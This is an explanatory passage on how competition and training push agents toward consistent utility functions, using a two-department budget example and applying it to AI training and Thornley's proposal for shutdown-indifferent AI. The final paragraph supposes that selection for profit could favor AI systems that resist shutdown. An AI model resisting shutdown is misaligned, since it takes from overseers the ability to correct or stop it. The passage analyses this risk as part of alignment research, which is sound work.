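Competition pushes an agent most strongly towards a utility function when survival depends on one measure, such as profit, and the agent keeps trading the same things against one another. Suppose two departments of a company each control their own budget and can veto transfers. One pays €50 for every hour of work it saves. The other turns down chances to save an hour for €20. Moving €100 from the first department to the second would lose two hours and save five. A rival that values an hour equally in every department saves three more hours for the same money. If it does this with every resource, it will behave much as if it had a single utility function.

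The pressure on a veto-bound agent is stronger if its parts can make binding agreements, if a central part can order the transfers, or if outsiders profit from its inconsistent choices. The pressure is weaker if the agent seldom meets the same trade-off twice, or if a law or a powerful ally shields it from rivals. Where a single error could be fatal, the agent may do better to keep a veto over dangerous actions, even if it makes all its other trade-offs at consistent rates.

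Training an AI system on a single score resembles the case of the two departments, but it closes only the gaps in the system's preferences that affect the score. If two options never compete during training, or always get the same score, training doesn't push the system to rank them. A designer can also reward a gap deliberately, as Thornley proposes in order to keep AI systems from caring when they are shut down. Training would then favor the incomplete preference. Selection could later work against it if companies chose among such systems by profit alone and the systems that resisted shutdown earned more.
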